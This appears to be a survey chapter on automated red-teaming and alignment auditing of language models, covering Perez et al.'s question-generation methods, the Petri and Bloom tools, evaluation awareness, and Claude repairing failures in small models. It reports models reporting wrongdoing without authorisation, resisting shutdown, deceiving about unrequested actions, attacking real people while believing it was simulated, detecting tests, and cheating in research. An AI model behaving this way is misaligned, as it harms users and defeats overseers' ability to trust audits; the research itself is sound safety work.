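If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept a false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, about the improvement that Gorbett and colleagues saw from mixing model families in one of their tests, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In that test, mixing families lowered the rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgements it didn't help at all.

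*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they agree when both are wrong. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but a second strong model is less likely to catch the ones it does make.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no correct answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the check could prove an error for 2% to 11%. It misses any mistake that both models make consistently, which is the kind a good judge is most likely to make.

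When a program can check each item, judges aren't needed. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a project in which a setting meant to limit the length of the judges' replies also applied to the model writing the test items and spoiled some of them. Four checks on the judges' overall behaviour missed the fault. When the researchers put the same kind of fault into a dataset whose items a program could check, the program caught it at once.

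A program still needs the right expected answer. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 software tests written by four language models. In 15.6% of the test failures, the test's expected answer was wrong. The tests also concentrated on normal inputs and left many unusual values and error conditions unchecked, which the researchers note is also true of tests written by people.

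## AI agents that audit frontier models and help repair them

ProbeLLM needs questions with a definite right answer, so it can't test whether a model flatters its users or lies about what it has done. To find failures like these, an auditor has to talk with the target model and judge how it behaved. In audits of frontier models, the most capable models that AI companies build, other language models now do both.

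These audits cover far more situations than people could work through by hand. However, recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and a model that does may behave differently with real users. A developer can therefore learn more from a bad result than from a clean one.

### Half a million questions from one prompt

The approach predates ChatGPT. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. The search ran without human involvement, whereas AdaTest, from the same year, relied on a person to select the tests.

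The researchers tried four ways of getting questions out of Gopher:

1. They gave it the line "List of questions to ask someone:" and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.
2. They put five of these questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn the most offensive replies. If the classifier gave a reply a probability $r$ of being offensive, the question's weight in the draw was $e^{10r}$. A question with $r = 0.9$ was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with $r = 0.1$.
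3. They fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had worked.
4. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for drawing offensive replies and penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier style.

With the weakest penalty, the tester trained by reinforcement learning drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", so it was mostly finding one kind of failure. The plain prompt succeeded much less often, but its questions were far more varied, and it still found 18,444 failures, which was enough to study. OPRO later showed the same lack of variety in the AutoDetect comparison.

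Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 questions into 100 groups with similar wording. In one group, the chatbot accepted dubious premises, for example when asked what it would steal if it could get away with it. They also traced some replies to Gopher's training data, where a joke about dyslexic people, for example, appeared 546 times. They suggested removing such text and adding examples in which a speaker rejects a premise, but they didn't retrain the chatbot to see if this would work.

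The count of failures depends on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, about 4,900 of the 18,444 failures would be false. Perez and colleagues recommend having people or other classifiers confirm the results when the classifier is unreliable. They avoided this problem for some other failures by checking replies with a program instead. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In a separate set of 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

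The researchers also compared Gopher's questions with 2,598 that people had been paid to write to provoke a chatbot. With a slightly stronger penalty, reinforcement learning produced questions about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. But people tended to provoke the chatbot by being offensive themselves. The classifier classified 36% of their questions as offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the plain prompt. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset. This is probably partly because Gopher generated far more questions, but people trying to be provocative can also easily overlook innocent questions that draw offensive replies.

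Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that people had made on chatbots. They found that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew larger, while other kinds of model did not. Half a million general questions would probably expose few serious failures in a current model, so a tester has to set up situations in which failure is more likely.

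### Petri builds a scenario around an instruction

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released a free tool for this in October 2025. It is called Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. An audit with Petri goes like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in plain English a situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. A language model called the auditor plans the scenario. It writes the target model's standing instructions and invents tools for it, such as an email account.
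3. The auditor plays the user. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so the target may "send" an email that goes nowhere.
4. If a line of conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another.
5. A judge scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

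The Agent-Testing Agent worked out its own list of weaknesses from the target's source code. With Petri, the person who writes the seeds has to do this, but Petri can place a model in situations that a developer couldn't safely create, such as working inside a company that is committing a crime.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. The average score for misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44. These scores depend heavily on the seeds, and adding 111 easy ones would roughly halve every model's score. A score of 0.15 also doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in 15% of conversations. Only the differences between models on the same seeds mean much, and Anthropic says that even those were hard to interpret for Sonnet 4.5 because it often speculated that it was being tested.

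### A company that puts sugar in its candy

Petri is perhaps most useful for working out why a failure occurs. In several pilot scenarios, target models discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders without asking anyone. Anthropic considers this inappropriate for current models because they often have incomplete information and could leak private information by mistake.

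The researchers then gave seven models a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing among the files. In other versions of the scenario, they removed one feature at a time, such as the managers' involvement in the wrongdoing or the instruction that let the model act on its own initiative.

Removing the models' freedom to act reduced reporting the most. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score for reporting in the original scenario, at about 0.8. GPT-5 scored about 0.25 in that scenario and under 0.05 when it was not free to act. Models also reported less when the managers were not involved or the conduct was harmless, but they sometimes reported even when the company's supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean.

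The candy cases suggest that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story, in which an employee finds a secret file and alerts the authorities. The original transcripts alone could not have supported such a good description of the failure mode. The researchers also checked what happened when the supposed cause was absent, whereas some users of AdaTest++ looked only for examples that confirmed their guess.

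### Bloom measures one behaviour at a time

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a second tool, which measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher already knows to look for. The researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. A language model explains what the behaviour would look like, invents many scenarios that might bring it out, and then plays the user and the tools in each. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

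The researchers measured four behaviours in 16 models: going along with a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage over a long task when instructed to, resisting shutdown or replacement, and favouring themselves when they had a stake in a decision. Each model went through three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour, for a total of 19,200 conversations across all models. Designing and running the tests took a few days.

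To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of 11 models, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Rank correlation measures only whether two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. A judge that always scored two points too high could still have a perfect correlation of 1 while pushing many harmless conversations over the cutoff of 7. The researchers therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best on the low and high ones.

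These results are encouraging, but the test used only 40 transcripts to cover 12 behaviours, three or four for each. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of the two models that performed best. Agreement might be lower for a new behaviour, so a researcher should label some transcripts before relying on the scores.

Another experiment tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour that the researchers had deliberately induced. For each of ten peculiar behaviours, they gave a Claude model secret instructions to act that way and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

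As in the Delft study's check with planted blind spots, the researchers told the tester what to look for, which makes the job easier. The result also depended on which model acted as the tester and played the user. One altered model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model when Opus 4.1 was the tester, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 was. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded there was little to worry about.

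Even the same tester can get different results from the same scenario. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some brought out the behaviour nearly every time and some almost never, but the rest varied a lot from run to run. If a scenario brings out the behaviour half the time, a single run has an even chance of missing it.

The shares that Bloom reports are useful mainly for comparing models, or versions of the same model, under the same settings. Like the tester's 40% in the late-negation example, they are not the failure rates that users will see.

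### More auditors and judges in the later versions

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. They include scenarios in which several AI agents could collude, and others in which professional duties conflict with ethical ones. Two models from different companies took turns as the auditor, and three models judged every transcript, so each target received 1,086 scores from 362 conversations. With this design, a model is less likely to score well merely because its own company's model tested it, although judges from different companies can still share errors, as Kohli's panel did.

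Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did. It would do something nobody had asked for, then misrepresent its actions when the auditor questioned it. A tester who asked only one question per conversation would at most have seen the unrequested action.

For the third version, Anthropic combined Petri with Bloom and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI. The handover was meant to make the results more credible by keeping the tool independent of any AI company. According to its *Inspect Petri* documentation, Meridian Labs now develops the tool with a team from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

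### How companies use audits before a release

Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic reports its own audits in system cards, which it publishes with new models. In one, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The next card, for Mythos 5.1, reports slightly worse results for misaligned behaviour overall. Anthropic still released that model, so a somewhat worse audit score doesn't stop a release by itself.

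Audits also serve as evidence in a broader argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, based on its alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, and what the company knows about their training. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

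The audit is only one kind of evidence about a model's behaviour. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, also covers staff reports from pilot use, automatic monitoring of the model at work and during training, and tests by outside organisations. Staff in pilot use are doing real work, so they may run into failures that no seed describes.

### What people still do

The nonprofit evaluator METR works differently from Petri. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reviewed the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed one Anthropic employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tasks of its own, such as open-ended research. METR was assessing how much the model could contribute to AI research more than searching for failures. For Mythos 5.2, METR used similar sources and judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on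 tasks with checkable results.

Experts also do some of the testing themselves in areas that few people understand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. On one problem, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the model also made subtle errors of judgement throughout, such as treating a minor variation on existing work as something new. An automated judge could easily make the same mistake, so it probably took people who knew the field to find this failure.

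Outside testers can do only what the company allows. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic could also edit METR's summaries for both models before METR approved them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some headline results in an earlier system card depend on internal tests that outsiders can't run. Petri is free to use, so outsiders could at least repeat that kind of audit once a model is public.

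### When the target suspects a test

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model's awareness that it may be in a test matters if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model would mislead users in 10% of an audit's scenarios if they were real, but does so in only 1% when it has considered that it may be in a test. If it considers this in 96% of conversations, 1,000 conversations will contain about 14 failures instead of 100. The developer could look only at the 40 conversations in which the model never mentioned a test. About 4 of those would be failures, but with so few cases the true rate could be between about 3% and 24%. Those 40 conversations may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the model could have recognised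 a test without writing it down.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can raise the possibility of a test without concluding that it is in one, and a cautious model might also raise it in real use.

Anthropic came closer to measuring how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. An investigating model examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audit conversations, and a judge then scored how much any such awareness had shaped Mythos 5.2's actions. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10, meaning that the awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no information about whether these choices made the model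 look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the audit results are unreliable but not in which direction to correct them.

The effect may well vary between models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its victims were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.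 The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

Newer models did better in such tests, but it is unclear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. An audit with an obviously artificial scenario can't settle this, because a model would be expected to pass in either case.

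### Making the scenarios more realistic

One response is to build tests that look more like real use. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand to add specific names, places and background, because the auditor had often filled in vague seeds with unconvincing details.

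They measured how often the target models said they might be in a test. For Claude models, the median reduction was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. The last figure is a relative reduction, so a model that had mentioned tests in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21%.

For most models, misaligned behaviour stayed at about the same level. This is mildly reassuring, since a large increase would have suggested that earlier audits had missed a lot. However, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, and the researchers found an explanation in the transcripts. To make the scenarios more natural, they had moved the opportunity for misconduct to later in the conversation and surrounded it with ordinary material, and some models never detected it. A lower failure rate in a more realistic test can therefore mean only that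 the target did not detect the opportunity.

Some clues that a model is being tested are essential to the test. A scenario about abuse of power, for example, has to give the model some power, which is unusual. Anthropic tried to remove only the avoidable clues, such as users who behave implausibly, and admits that it isn't always clear which clues are avoidable.

Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target model inside the real software it is normally used with, under its real standing instructions. For coding agents, this made tests harder to tell from genuine sessions. In another technique, the target model criticises the auditor's drafts until they look more natural. With this technique, models mentioned being tested about half as often. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. But when shown a test next to a genuine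 conversation, the models still picked out the genuine one more than half the time.

Making scenarios realistic also uses computing power that could go into a longer search. With similar computing power, an auditor that tried more lines of conversation found worse behaviour, but its scenarios were less realistic. The longer search is probably better for developers who want examples of failures to repair, but they need realistic scenarios to know whether a clean result is trustworthy.

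### Claude repairs ten failures in small models

Auditing tools also make it possible to automate repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude try to repair ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method and the data for it, trained the model, tested it on public benchmarks and used the results to try again, feedback that GPT-3.5 did not have in the Delft study.

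The researchers measured how much of the "safety gap" each repair closed. If $s_0$ is the model's score before the repair, $s_1$ is its score afterwards, and 100 is a perfect score, the share is

$$\frac{s_1 - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

A model whose score rises from 60 to 90 has closed 75% of its gap to 100. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They closed an average of 85% on deception over several runs with Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the target.

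A method can score well on a fixed benchmark because it suits only those questions. Some methods could also have scored well partly by luck, since Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. Anthropic's researchers therefore also tested the best methods on benchmarks that Claude had not seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and with Petri, and the methods they tested still worked. Petri holds a new conversation with each repaired model, so this retest is more demanding than ProbeLLM's.

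### 28 researchers with one attempt each

Claude also outscored 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods. On deception, the proposals from six of them closed 20% of the gap on average.

That comparison exaggerates Claude's lead because it sets Claude's best method after more than 150 attempts against the average of six people's ideas. Claude's method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. If both comparisons used the same benchmarks, the best proposal closed roughly 65% to 70% of the gap, and the other five must have averaged only about 10%. As with the ten annotators who tested the travel planner, the people look much better when judged by the group's best result.

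The experts also couldn't test their proposals and revise them. Anthropic acknowledges this and doesn't regard the study as a direct comparison. The study shows that an AI agent that can run experiments does better than experts who can't, which is useful to know when experiments are easy to run. It doesn't show whether the experts would have caught up with 150 attempts of their own, which would have taken them far more than eight hours.

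Claude mostly refined methods that researchers had already published, so its win did not come from having more original ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used the same technique, which trains the model on its own answers that did not flatter the user. Claude found a better way to collect those answers. It adjusted the model's internal activity while the model was writing, which steered the model away from flattery and gave cleaner training examples. The repair still worked through the training data, as it did in AdaTest and the Delft study.

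Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so screening the data can't replace testing the trained model.

### Side effects and a larger model

Safety training can make a model refuse reasonable requests, so the researchers rejected every method that reduced the model's general abilities. This is partly why the published repairs had no measured side effects. The researchers checked only abilities they had chosen in advance, so a repair may have damaged something else, as the CheckList repairs often did. They also didn't test whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

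The method needs a benchmark for each failure as well. A failure that is very rare, or that nobody has noticed yet, has none.

Claude sometimes tried to cheat, so an automated researcher's reports of its own success need a separate check. Another Claude model, Opus 4.8, reviewed about 1,600 transcripts of the research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks this review caught most of the cheating, because current models still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but it doesn't expect this to hold for every future model.

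In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired a more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

Anthropic calculates that this was about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure. The figure probably overstates Sonnet 5's advantage, because Sonnet 5 only had to improve scores on a known set of failures. The normal procedure also has to prepare a model for millions of users, some of whom will ask for things that no benchmark covers.
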